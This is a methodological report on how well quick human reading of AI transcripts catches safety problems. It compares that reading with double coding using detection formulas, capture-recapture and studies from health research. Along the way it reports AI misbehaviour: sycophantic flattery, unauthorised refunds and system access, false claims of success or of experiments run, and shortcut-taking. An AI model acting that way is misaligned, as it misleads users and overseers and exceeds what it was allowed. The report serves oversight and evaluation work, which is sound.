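# How reliably rapid human review of AI outputs finds safety problems

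## What rapid review is and what it is compared with

Rapid review is a check of an AI model's outputs for safety problems in which one person reads each transcript once, quickly, and notes what looks wrong, without full coding. A transcript is the full record of one AI conversation or agent run, including any tool calls. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, and a tool call is one use of such a tool. Rapid review needs almost no preparation and produces results the same day.

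The standard of comparison is systematic coding, a method from social research. Trained reviewers, usually two per transcript, apply a codebook (a written list of categories with definitions and examples) to every transcript in a set and settle their differences. No published study appears to have run both rapid review and systematic coding on the same outputs of a deployed model. Any estimate of what rapid review misses therefore has to draw on probability theory, tests in other fields, and studies of either procedure alone.

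### One day and 300 transcripts

Suppose a reviewer has eight hours to read 300 transcripts from an agent that handles flight bookings. Split evenly, that is 96 seconds per transcript. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports that the UK AI Security Institute's tests of agents produce thousands of transcripts, each equivalent to dozens of pages of text. Even at 24 pages each, the reviewer's 300 transcripts would total 7,200 pages.

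The rapid reviewer first chooses which transcripts to read. A random sample of 60 would allow eight minutes for each. The reviewer can instead pick transcripts that seem likely to contain problems. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) suggests, for instance, runs that hit an error or a length limit, or successful runs with suspiciously few steps, where the agent may have found an unintended shortcut. It also suggests reading just the start and end of some transcripts to get through more of them. When the reviewer sees something odd, they write a line in their own words, perhaps "refund issued without checking the fare rules, transcript 41". Nobody else looks at the transcript. By evening the reviewer has a page listing five or six problems, with an example of each.

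Systematic coding of the same 300 transcripts starts with writing a codebook, which takes some open reading. Dubois and colleagues give a small example, written for an AI grader, from cybersecurity tests in which agents sometimes declined to do the task. It has four categories: no refusal; partial refusal, after which the agent still makes meaningful progress; indirect refusal, in which it avoids the task without saying so; and critical refusal, in which it never attempts the task. Using a codebook like this, two reviewers would practise on a few transcripts and then label all 300 without seeing each other's labels. The team would then settle disagreements through discussion or a further reviewer, a step called adjudication. It would report a count for each category and how often the two reviewers agreed before adjudication.

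Research teams often leave out parts of the procedure. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate ordinary computer applications, ten graduate students read the failed runs. They marked each item on the task's checklist as pass or fail, identified the step that caused the failure and the step where it first became visible, and cited the steps that supported each label. For three of the agents, a second annotator also labeled 30% of the transcripts, and a third resolved disagreements.

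Either procedure can also start from a scanner, which is an AI model or program that searches transcripts for a defined behaviour. A scanner or a live monitor flags transcripts that may contain a problem, and a person can then read the flagged transcripts first.

The closest published comparison of the two is in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It says that reading transcripts manually builds intuition for how agents fail and catches subtle problems that automated checks miss, but that coverage is inconsistent, reviewers tire and the process yields few clear numbers. It rates structured grading by trained raters highest for quality of judgement, but says this is slow and expensive, and someone has to reconcile the raters' disagreements. The engineers advise teams to read a sample of transcripts every week and to reserve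 structured studies for calibrating AI graders and judging subjective outputs. The guide gives no measurements to support these claims or recommendations.

### What the reader is looking for

In this report, a safety-relevant problem is an output or action that harms someone or plausibly could, or that misleads the people responsible for the model about what it did. A clumsy sentence does not count, and an honest failure to finish a task counts only if it leads to harm.

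In chat, the typical safety problem is harmful advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, too eager to please. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Agents can also take unauthorised actions, such as issuing a refund that company policy forbids or logging in to a system outside the task, and can falsely report success. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent finishes by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the airline's database holds no reservation.

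A test score can hide all of these. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that a pass or fail discards the actions and reasoning that led to it. A coding agent that fails through a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the codebase. Successes can be just as misleading. The paper cites an analysis of web agents in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved violations of the policy the agents were told to follow.

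In their own case study, Kirgis and colleagues used τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent serves a simulated passenger under a written airline policy. Two older models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in when the passenger pressed for something the policy forbade. That ratio is rough because it is based on 13 tasks and an AI judge, but a pass rate would not have shown the difference. The transcripts also revealed errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 tasks. Excluding those tasks raised the average share that a model completed on all of five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%.

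Kirgis and colleagues argue that better tests would not make reading transcripts unnecessary, because designers cannot foresee every shortcut an agent will find. The record so far supports them. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a large comparison of agents, reports a problem discovered only after the runs were finished: one agent supplied with a benchmark had examples from that benchmark in its instructions. An automated analysis of transcripts found the problem, so the case supports examining transcripts but provides little evidence of how well a hurried person would do it.

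Reviewers can miss problems even when they have transcripts. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of agents that carry out research projects, describes agents that claimed results their code did not produce, or methods that their logs show they never ran. A reviewer can't detect this from the final report alone and has to compare it with the code, data and logs. With eight minutes per transcript, that comparison is the first step reviewers skip.

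### Coverage, agreement and cost

Coverage is the share of distinct problems in a body of outputs that a review finds. The same wrongful refund counts once, even if it appears in forty transcripts. Nobody has a complete list of the problems in real traffic, so researchers measure coverage against a reference set, the fullest list available. They can build one by pooling what several careful reviewers found. They can also plant known problems, called seeded flaws, in real material and check whether reviewers find them.

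Detection rate is a narrower measure: the share of problems in the transcripts read that the reviewer notices. A reviewer can have a high detection rate and still have poor coverage. For example, a reviewer who notices 90% of the problems in the transcripts they read, but reads only 60 of 300, has an 18% chance of finding a problem that occurs in just one of the 300.

The resource that review uses is mostly reviewers' time. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report theirs in unusual detail in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Three experts used a written guideline to identify the agent and step that caused each failure in 184 records of failed runs by teams of agents. They divided the records among themselves, discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, and then checked one another's work. The experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, or about 27 minutes per record. At that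 rate, the 300 booking transcripts would take 137 hours, or seventeen working days, compared with one day for the rapid reviewer. This may overstate the time needed to apply a simple codebook, because tracing a failure to its decisive step is harder than deciding whether most safety categories apply. However, the 27 minutes covered much less than two full readings of each record, and the experts were still unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first labels.

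Chat transcripts are shorter but not always easier to review. According to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, thoroughly reviewing a single conversation can take extensive research and is often feasible only with AI assistance.

Agreement is how often independent reviewers give the same transcript the same label. Researchers usually also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two reviewers for chance; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the annotators agreed on 89% to 99% of judgements about whether an agent had completed its task, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.88. A rapid review by one person has no agreement figure, so readers cannot tell whether a colleague would have listed the same problems.

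Two reviewers can agree about a transcript and both be wrong, for instance because they skimmed past the same tool call. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, found signs of this problem among trained coders. Three coders and five AI models applied a 72-item codebook to 2,560 messages from a deployed AI platform for school teachers. An independent expert then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. The human coders agreed with each other about the category covering English language skills about as well as they did overall. But when a human and a model differed over that category, the expert endorsed it 61% of the time when only the model had applied it and 30% when only the human had. Liu and colleagues conclude that two coders can reliably agree while both apply a category too rarely. Their evidence comes from a single expert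 and, for most categories, fewer than two dozen disputed cases, so they claim only that this can happen and leave open how often it does.

An overall agreement rate can also hide how much reviewers disagree about which items are faulty. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty airline tasks with one by a team at Amazon. The two teams agreed on 41 of 50 tasks, or 82%. But only 20 of the 29 tasks that at least one team considered faulty were on both lists.

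Adjudication also makes agreement figures harder to interpret. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how models behave when users push them, adjudication raised agreement among human coders from 0.46 to 0.79 on a scale similar to kappa. According to the study, the higher figure largely measures how consistent one person's rulings were. Only the figure from before adjudication measures how much the coders agreed when working separately.

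### Three ways to lose a problem

A review can lose a problem at selection, at reading or at judgement, and the remedies differ.

Review can miss a problem at the selection stage if the transcript that contains it never reaches a reader. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company found the incidents by searching its past test transcripts. Fortune (2026) reported that the search covered 141,006 runs and was prompted by a similar disclosure from OpenAI. If each incident occupied one run, a random sample of 300 runs would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of them. Scanners also miss problems at this stage. Dubois and colleagues found a few refusals by searching for the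 words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", then discovered by hand that other transcripts contained clear refusals in different words.

At the reading stage, the reviewer overlooks a problem that is in the transcript. Fatigue and long transcripts contribute, and so does lack of knowledge, since a reviewer who does not know the airline's fare rules will see nothing wrong with a forbidden refund. Reading more transcripts will not help such a reviewer much, but spending more time on each one might, as might adding a second reviewer who knows different things.

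A problem is lost at judgement when someone notices it but the warning is not acted on. Before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, its in-house experts tried the model by hand in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The formal tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI launched the update in April 2025, began to withdraw it within days, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The example is imperfect because no tester had explicitly named sycophancy as the problem, but the decision-makers did receive a vague warning and set it aside in favour of the test and trial results.

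A codebook gives some protection here, because the team decides what counts as a problem before anyone is under pressure to meet a launch date. But coders who work strictly from a codebook with no category for flattery have nowhere to record it, while someone reading freely can at least note that the model seems odd. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category for AI graders for much the same reason, and human coders could use one too.

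### Finding a problem and estimating how common it is

Discovery means establishing that a problem exists, and one confirmed transcript is enough. Reviewers need much more evidence for estimation, which means working out the problem's prevalence (the share of transcripts that contain it).

Kirgis and colleagues say that any analysis should start by choosing between these aims, because the choice sets the burden of proof. Their example is a search for coding agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, and a person can check each suspected case, so false alarms do little harm and the priority should be to miss as few events as possible. When the aim is to measure how a behaviour relates to success or failure, false alarms and misses both distort the result, and the labels need testing against human judgement on transcripts that were not used to design them.

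The two aims also need different samples. Suppose the reviewer of the booking agent picks 60 transcripts because they contain errors, and finds wrongful refunds in twelve. This shows that wrongful refunds happen, but the 20% is not an estimate for all 300 transcripts, because the reviewer chose ones that were likely to have problems. Dubois and colleagues recommend deliberately over-sampling rare but serious material, such as conversations about mental health crises. This is sensible for discovery, but it inflates the raw count, which then has to be corrected to estimate how common a problem is. They also say that exploratory reading is not rigorous evidence by itself.

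A rapid review does not need to give a reliable estimate of how common problems are if its audience only wants a list of things to fix. But a reviewer who reads 60 transcripts, finds nothing and declares the agent safe has made a claim about prevalence. The strength of that claim depends on the sample size and on the reviewer's detection rate, which rapid review does not measure.

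## How many problems a review of a given size and cost will miss

The probability that a review will miss a problem can be calculated from three numbers: how many transcripts the reviewer reads (n), the problem's prevalence (p) and the reviewer's detection rate for it (d).

### The chance of finding a problem at least once

Take one transcript picked at random. The reviewer finds the problem there only if the transcript contains it, which has probability p, and the reviewer then notices it, which has probability d. The chance of both is pd, so the chance of no find in that transcript is 1 − pd. If the transcripts are independent of each other, the chance of no find in all n of them is (1 − pd)^n. The chance of finding the problem at least once is therefore:

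1 − (1 − pd)^n

For a reviewer who reads 500 transcripts and notices 60% of the problems in them, the formula gives:

| Prevalence | Average number of affected transcripts among the 500 | Chance of at least one find |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 95% |
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.05 | 3% |

A prevalence of 0.01% may sound negligible, but a chatbot that has a million conversations would produce about a hundred cases.

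When pd is small, the result depends almost entirely on npd, the average number of finds. Doubling the number of transcripts therefore helps as much as doubling the detection rate. But the detection rate can't exceed 1, so even a perfect reader of 500 transcripts would have only a 5% chance of finding the 0.01% problem. A reader with a detection rate of 0.6 would need about 50,000 transcripts for a 95% chance.

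Epidemiologists use the same formula to look for rare infections. *Combining information from surveys of several species* uses it to assess whether Sweden, Finland and mainland Norway are free of a parasitic tapeworm, with n as the number of animals tested and d as the sensitivity of the test. A laboratory can measure a test's sensitivity on animals known to carry the parasite, but few teams that review transcripts have measured the sensitivity of their reviews.

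Software inspections provide a rough comparison. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites a literature review in which inspections found an average of 57% of the defects in code and design documents. That is close to the 0.6 assumed above, but an inspection usually has more than one reader. The paper also cites a controlled experiment in which a single inspector was significantly less effective than two. A detection rate of 0.6 may therefore be too high for one person reading quickly.

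The formula also assumes that the reviewer has an independent chance of noticing the problem in each affected transcript. This is reasonable if reviewers miss problems because their attention lapses, but not if they miss them because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. Suppose that 60% of reviewers know the airline's fare rules and always spot a forbidden refund, while the other 40% never do. The average detection rate is still 0.6. But with a prevalence of 1% and 500 transcripts, the chance that a randomly chosen reviewer finds the problem is just under 60%, compared with 95% in the table.

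### What finding nothing proves

A review that finds nothing can put an upper bound on prevalence. The usual bound is the prevalence at which the review would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing. For a reader who catches every problem, this is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where n is the number of outputs reviewed. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so p is roughly 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

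*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. The paper gives the rule for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 3%, but has not shown that the operation is safe.

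If a reviewer finds no problems in n transcripts, the upper bound on the problem rate is 3/n, assuming the reviewer notices every problem. Reviewers overlook some, so the bound has to be divided by the detection rate d, giving 3/(nd). For 60 transcripts, the bound is 5% with perfect detection and 10% with a detection rate of 0.5. At the lower detection rate, finding nothing would be compatible with a forbidden refund in one of every twelve bookings.

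Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, applied this calculation to transcripts from tests of AI agents, looking for flaws in the tests such as answers left where the agent could find them. To rule out a flaw that affects 5% or more of transcripts, a perfect reader would have to read 59 and find nothing. The number rises to about 75 at the 80% detection rate they assumed for people, and to about 120 at the 50% they assumed for scanners. For a limit of 2.5%, they give 99 transcripts for a perfect reader and 199 at a detection rate of 50%, but those figures match a limit of 3%. The formula gives 119 and 239 for 2.5%.

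The 80% figure is a planning assumption, not a measurement. Mohl and colleagues warn that their human graders may have missed violations, particularly in long transcripts with hard-to-read code.

The meaning of a zero count depends heavily on which cases were reviewed, as a small study of AI judges shows. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) gave AI models source passages containing a planted false claim and asked them to answer questions from the passages. The model that wrote each answer and other models then checked it against the original passages. Sometimes a judge reported an error in an answer that had avoided the planted claim, which looked like a false alarm. One person reviewed 25 of these cases and confirmed none as false alarms. In 22, the judge had found a different, genuine error; in two, the automatic label was wrong; and one was unclear.

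Selvam and Ghosh found no definite false alarms in 25 cases and used the rule of three to report an upper bound of about 12% (3/25) on the false alarm rate. The sample is slightly too small for that rule, but the exact calculation gives a similar bound of 11%. The one unclear case matters more, because the bound rises to nearly 18% if it was a false alarm. Selvam and Ghosh also picked cases to explain why the judges had flagged them, so it is unclear what population either bound would apply to. They say that the review does not estimate how common false alarms are.

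Even with a random sample, 95% confidence does not mean a 95% probability that the problem is absent. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* (Meletis, Conrady and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the chance that a survey would detect a disease if it were present from the chance that the disease is absent after the survey finds nothing. The second also depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Suppose a team thinks an agent is equally likely to have a certain problem at a prevalence of 0.1% or not to have it at all. After the 500-transcript review finds nothing, the probability that the problem is absent rises only from 50% to 57%. If the possible prevalence were 1% instead, the same result would raise the probability to 95%.

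Finding one instance of a problem does not show that the problem is common. Guidance on animal disease in *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross-border pathogens* notes that if every test is negative, investigators can conclude that prevalence is below their chosen threshold, but one positive does not show that it is above the threshold. Similarly, one forbidden refund in 500 transcripts proves that the agent can issue them, but the reviewer may have happened to catch an event that occurs only once in 10,000 transcripts.

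### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

A team can estimate how many problems it has missed if two people read the same transcripts independently. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch probably included most of the population. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe how software engineers apply this method to defects.

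Suppose reviewer A finds 24 distinct problems and reviewer B finds 20, with 12 in common:

| | B found | B missed |
|---|---|---|
| A found | 12 | 12 |
| A missed | 8 | 8 (estimated) |

Reviewer A found 12 of the 20 problems that reviewer B found, or 60%. If B's list is a fair sample of all the problems, the 24 problems A found should be about 60% of the total, which makes the total about 24/0.6 = 40. Together the reviewers found 32 problems, so an estimated eight were missed by both. The estimated detection rates are 60% for A and 50% for B.

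The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a small overlap. The statistician Douglas Chapman's correction for small samples lowers the estimated total slightly, to 39. *Hepatitis A surveillance*, a study that compared two registers of cases, gives a formula for the 95% interval around Chapman's estimate. For the two reviewers, this interval runs from 30 to 48 problems. They have already found 32, so the total can't be lower than that, and the rest of the interval corresponds to between 0 and 16 missed problems.

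This interval covers only chance variation, not blind spots that the reviewers share. Suppose the transcripts also contain 20 problems that neither reviewer could recognise, perhaps because neither knows the fare rules. The reviewers would still find 24 and 20 problems, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 40. But the true total would be 60, and their coverage would be 53% instead of 80%.

The estimate can be too low even when reviewers have some chance of noticing every problem. Suppose there are 30 obvious problems, of which each reviewer notices 80%, and 30 subtle ones, of which each notices 20%. On average, each reviewer finds 30 problems, and about 20 appear on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of 44 problems, although there are 60. It implies that the reviewers together missed four or five, when they missed about 20. Most of the overlap comes from the obvious problems,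 which makes both reviewers appear more thorough than they are.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested capture-recapture on data from inspections of software requirements documents. The estimates tended to be too low, and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about using two inspectors, but they relied on simulations and judged an estimate by whether it led to the right decision about a second inspection. Chapman's version of the method led to better decisions than the common practice of never inspecting again. A rough estimate can be good enough for deciding whether to read the transcripts again, even if it is too unreliable to publish as a count of the remaining problems.

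Epidemiologists have the same difficulty when one source of reports feeds another. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends using at least three sources, because researchers with only two cannot check whether they are independent. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* supplements Chapman's formula with a lower-bound estimator that is less sensitive to dependence. For transcripts, a third reviewer with different knowledge would probably help more than one with the same training as the first two.

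False alarms, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If four of the problems that only A reported turn out not to be problems, A's total falls to 20 and the estimated total falls from 40 to 33. The reviewers also have to decide which entries on their lists describe the same problem. If they fail to match "refund issued without checking the fare rules" with "agent ignored refund policy", the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises.

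Another approach is to have someone carefully read a sample of what the first reviewer passed as clean. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in the software that prepares and runs AI models, tested its initial filter this way. People reviewed 600 of the records the filter had excluded and found four that belonged in the study, which implied about 45 wrongly excluded records overall, or up to roughly 100 at the paper's 95% bound. The same check would work for a rapid review if the problems were fairly common. But if a problem occurs in one transcript in 500 and the first reviewer misses half the cases, 600 careful readings would probably find none. Planting flaws is then a cheaper way to measure the detection rate, though a planted flaw may be easier or harder to notice than a real one.

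### Stopping when nothing new turns up

Qualitative researchers often stop collecting material when new interviews or documents produce no new themes, a point they call saturation. A transcript reviewer can use the same rule, stopping after, say, 50 transcripts in a row without a new kind of problem. This doesn't require a second reviewer or a sample size chosen in advance.

Reading until no new kinds of problem appear (saturation) works much better for common problems than for rare ones. Suppose an agent has ten kinds of problem that each occur in 5% of transcripts, and ten that each occur in 0.1%. A reviewer who notices a problem 60% of the time it appears reads 200 transcripts. They will almost certainly find all ten common kinds, but on average only about one of the rare kinds. The next 50 transcripts then have roughly a 75% chance of revealing nothing new, in which case the reviewer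 would probably stop, with about nine of the 20 kinds still undiscovered.

A less attentive reviewer can reach this point sooner, because they notice new kinds of problem less often and so are more likely to have a long run without finding one. The two-reviewer method gives some warning of such carelessness, because if careless reviewers make independent mistakes, their lists will overlap little. Neither method reveals a problem that nobody involved can recognise.

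Stopping at saturation is sensible for a team that wants to know the main ways an agent fails. For rare but serious problems, a team does better to choose the lowest prevalence it wants to detect and calculate the sample size from that.

### What 200 hours of review can find

With a fixed budget, reading each transcript more carefully raises the detection rate but reduces the number of transcripts reviewed. The table compares two ways of spending 200 reviewer-hours. The times and detection rates are assumptions, chosen to give double coding (systematic coding with two reviewers per transcript) a large advantage in accuracy.

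| | Rapid review | Double coding |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed reviewer time per transcript | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Assumed detection rate | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Transcripts read in 200 hours | 2,400 | 171 |
| Chance of a find if prevalence is 1 in 50 | over 99% | 96% |
| Chance of a find if prevalence is 1 in 500 | 91% | 27% |
| Chance of a find if prevalence is 1 in 5,000 | 21% | 3% |
| Upper bound on prevalence after finding nothing | 0.25% | 1.9% |

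For common problems, the choice between rapid review and double coding hardly matters. For a problem that occurs in one in 500 transcripts, rapid review has a large advantage because it covers fourteen times as many transcripts, while double coding is less than twice as likely to notice the problem in a transcript that contains it. This comparison leaves out the time needed to write a codebook and train the coders. If that took 40 of the 200 hours, double coding would cover 137 transcripts and its chance of finding at least one example would fall to 22%.

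For any detection rates and review times, the method with the higher detection rate per minute spent on each transcript is expected to find more problems per hour, whatever the prevalence. This ratio is 0.5/5, or 0.1, for rapid review and 0.9/70, or about 0.013, for double coding. Rapid review would be expected to find fewer problems per hour only if its detection rate fell below 0.9 × 5/70, or about 6%.

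The same arithmetic can help a team choose its budget. Meletis and colleagues suggest adding the cost of surveillance to the expected cost of error, which is the chance of missing a disease multiplied by the cost of its consequences. Doubling the rapid review to 400 hours would cut the chance of missing the one-in-500 problem from 9% to just under 1%. If the problem is certain to exist, the extra 200 hours are worthwhile when missing it would cost more than about 2,400 hours of reviewers' time.

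Double coding is better than rapid review for estimating prevalence. Suppose the true prevalence is 10%. Rapid review with a detection rate of 0.5 would give an estimate of about 5%, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. Double coding would give an estimate of about 9%, plus or minus four points. The rapid estimate has a narrower interval, but that interval excludes the true value. A team could correct the rapid estimate by dividing it by the detection rate, but only if it had measured that rate. Mohl and colleagues calculate that about 200 transcripts are enough to estimate a prevalence below 10% to within five points, so the 171 double-coded transcripts are nearly enough.

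### When the assumptions fail

Five minutes is plausible for reviewing a short chat but not a long agent run. At an assumed reading speed of 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads 1,250 words in five minutes. A 24-page transcript at 500 words a page has 12,000 words and takes 48 minutes to read, so the rapid reviewer would see about a tenth of it. If the evidence of a problem is equally likely to be anywhere in the transcript, and the reviewer notices 60% of the problems in the part they read, they will find about 6% of the problems overall.

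That would put rapid review almost exactly at the break-even point. But the 70 minutes would also be too short, since two complete readings would take 96 minutes before any discussion. Correcting this lowers the break-even rate to just under 5%, so rapid review would keep a slight advantage instead of the large one in the table. A reviewer who knows where to look, such as at the agent's final message and refund calls, could do much better than reading a tenth of the text would suggest.

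The 70 minutes look reasonable for shorter records. The experts who traced agent failures in the study by Zhang and colleagues averaged about 27 minutes per record, so two readings at that pace would leave about 16 minutes for settling differences. But Mohl and colleagues cite tests of agents that can use between 100 million and a billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, reading even 100 million of them once would take 5,000 hours. At that length, both rapid review and double coding require software to select what people read.

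Reviewers can find some problems, such as an agent's false claim to have run an experiment, only by reading the output in full. If rapid review detects such a problem 1% of the time and double coding still detects it 90% of the time, the comparison reverses in favor of double coding. At a prevalence of one in 500, 200 hours of rapid review has a 5% chance of finding the problem, compared with 27% for double coding. An average detection rate of 0.5 can hide such a low rate, because a reviewer may notice nearly all the offensive replies but hardly any of the invented results.

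The assumption of random sampling also often fails. Meletis and colleagues say that simple surveillance calculations make three assumptions that are usually wrong: that the test is perfect, that every individual is equally likely to be infected, and that every individual is equally likely to be tested. Tests of AI agents add a complication because teams often run the same task several times. Suppose the 2,400 transcripts come from 12 attempts at each of 200 tasks, and the problem appears on one task in 500, whenever the agent attempts it. The chance that any of the 200 tasks triggers the problem is only 33%, so rapid review can't reach 91% however well people read. Double coding of 171 different tasks would still have a 27% chance of finding the problem.

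A non-random sample can also help. If reviewers can use error logs or a scanner to select a group of transcripts in which the problem occurs once in 50 instead of once in 500, double coding 171 of them has a 96% chance of finding it. That is a higher chance than rapid review of 2,400 random transcripts gives. Rapid review would benefit from the same selection if the group were large enough, but selection does not help find problems that cause no logged error or scanner flag.

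Mohl and colleagues guarded against this by having people check both transcripts their scanners had flagged and transcripts they had not. They aimed for 25 of each from every test, then weighted the results to represent the full set. If a team read 25 of 50 flagged transcripts and 25 of 950 unflagged ones, each flagged transcript they read would count as two and each unflagged one as 38. One problem found among the unflagged transcripts would add 38 to the estimated total, which makes the estimate unstable when problems are rare. Mohl and colleagues wanted 100 confirmed violations to measure how well a scanner worked. At a prevalence of 10%, finding that many by random sampling would have meant screening about 1,000 transcripts. Even with their more efficient sample, they had difficulty finding enough.

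The formula also leaves out false alarms. Mohl and colleagues assume that someone checks every suspected violation and removes the false ones, an assumption that is also usual in disease surveillance. At a prevalence of one in 500, the rapid reviewer of 2,400 transcripts would find between two and three real cases on average. If the reviewer also wrongly flagged 5% of the other transcripts, checking those 120 or so false alarms at 30 minutes each would add 60 hours to the 200. To stay within the budget, the reviewer would have to cut the sample to about 1,850 transcripts, which would lower the chance of finding at least one real case from 91% to 84%. If the reviewer wrongly flagged 20%, the chance would fall to 66%.

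## Rapid against full analysis in qualitative research

The detection rates in the comparison of rapid review with double coding were assumptions. Health services researchers have come closer to measuring how quick and thorough analyses differ, because hospitals and health agencies often want interview results within weeks. Four published studies compare rapid qualitative analysis with full coding. In three of them, analysts applied both methods to the same interviews, so readers can see what each method left out.

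Rapid qualitative analysis is much slower than rapid review of AI outputs. It takes roughly an hour per interview, follows a written template and usually involves a second analyst. Comparisons of rapid and full analysis are therefore better evidence of what a team loses by skipping full coding than of what one hurried reader misses.

### From interview to findings

Rapid qualitative analysis shortens only the work that follows the interviews, whereas older methods such as rapid ethnography shorten the whole study, from fieldwork to report. Most of these researchers use or adapt a version from Alison Hamilton of the University of California, Los Angeles, who taught it to researchers at the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Evidence about how well such methods work has lagged behind their use. Norman, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Approaches to enabling rapid evaluation of innovations in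 health and social care*, reviewed 162 studies and found little research comparing rapid with ordinary evaluation.

Gale, Wu and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure step by step in *Comparison of rapid vs in-depth qualitative analytic methods*. They had 30 interviews, 10 with pharmacists and 20 with primary care staff, about a programme in the Veterans Health Administration, the US public health service for military veterans. In the programme, pharmacists met doctors and other primary care staff to encourage safer opioid prescribing.

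The analysts first summarised each interview in a two-column table. The left column listed topics from the interview questions and questions that the programme's managers wanted answered. In the right column, an analyst wrote the key points from the transcript and copied out useful quotations. The team tried the table on one transcript, revised it and tried it on another. Two analysts then filled in a table for every interview, and a senior colleague reviewed the summaries and had a few changed.

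Next, the team combined the 30 summaries in a spreadsheet called a matrix, with a separate sheet for each group of participants. For each theme, the matrix showed what had worked well, what needed improvement and the quotations that supported each point. The training theme, for instance, had separate entries for sharing resources among pharmacists, learning an interviewing technique and practising through role play. The team discussed and re-sorted the matrix over several meetings, then wrote a report with recommendations for the managers.

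About six months later, the team returned to the transcripts for line-by-line coding. Their codebook came from the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, a standard list of factors that help or hinder the adoption of a new practice. One code covered people's belief in their own ability to carry out the change. Four coders separately coded the same two transcripts, discussed every coded passage until they agreed, and then did the same with two more transcripts. They then split into pairs to code the remaining interviews and settle disagreements. Finally, they identified the main themes using the number of times each code appeared and the strength of the passages.

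The main difference is what happens to a passage that seems unimportant at first. In line-by-line coding it is labeled and kept, so an analyst can return to it if similar passages appear later. In rapid analysis, anyone who works only from the matrix won't see the passage unless it was included in the summary.

### Two teams, one set of interviews

*Can rapid approaches to qualitative analysis deliver timely, valid findings* (Taylor, Henshall and colleagues, 2018) is the most informative comparison because separate teams carried out the rapid and full analyses. The material was 21 interviews, a focus group with 12 midwives, and eight documents from an evaluation of a new home birth service at an English hospital.

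Two researchers did most of the rapid analysis. They worked through two transcripts together, then divided up the rest and allowed themselves an hour for each. They noted only the main issues. Some months later, a second team coded the same material in full, using a form of thematic analysis, which groups coded passages into themes. This team knew the aims of the evaluation but had not seen the rapid team's results. The two teams then compared their reports and classed each finding as a match, a partial match or no match.

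The rapid team reported 131 findings and the thematic team 153. Including partial matches, the rapid findings overlapped with 79% of the thematic ones, while the thematic findings overlapped with 63% of the rapid ones. Full matches alone covered 51% of the thematic findings and 54% of the rapid ones, so the rapid team's apparent advantage disappears when partial matches are excluded.

Findings that the teams counted as a full match could still differ greatly in detail. For example, the thematic team reported "issues around communication with ambulances/paramedics", while the rapid team reported that some paramedics did not know the service existed and that news of a birth had taken up to 30 minutes to get from paramedics to midwives. The rapid team's version gives a manager far more to act on. Each team gave more detail than the other on some topics.

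The two teams' recommendations overlapped less. The rapid team made 64 and the thematic team made 93. The rapid team's recommendations at least partly matched 55% of the thematic team's, and the thematic team's at least partly matched 59% of the rapid team's.

The teams also looked into why findings had no match:

| Reason | Rapid findings absent from the thematic report | Thematic findings absent from the rapid report |
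|---|---|---|
| The other team simply missed it | 16 | 17 |
| It was a specific detail | 10 | 11 |
| It was good news, which the thematic team did not report | 15 | 0 |
| It was an inference from what the data did not contain | 5 | 1 |
| The rapid team thought it was wrong | 0 | 3 |
| The rapid team held it back as politically awkward | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 46 | 34 |

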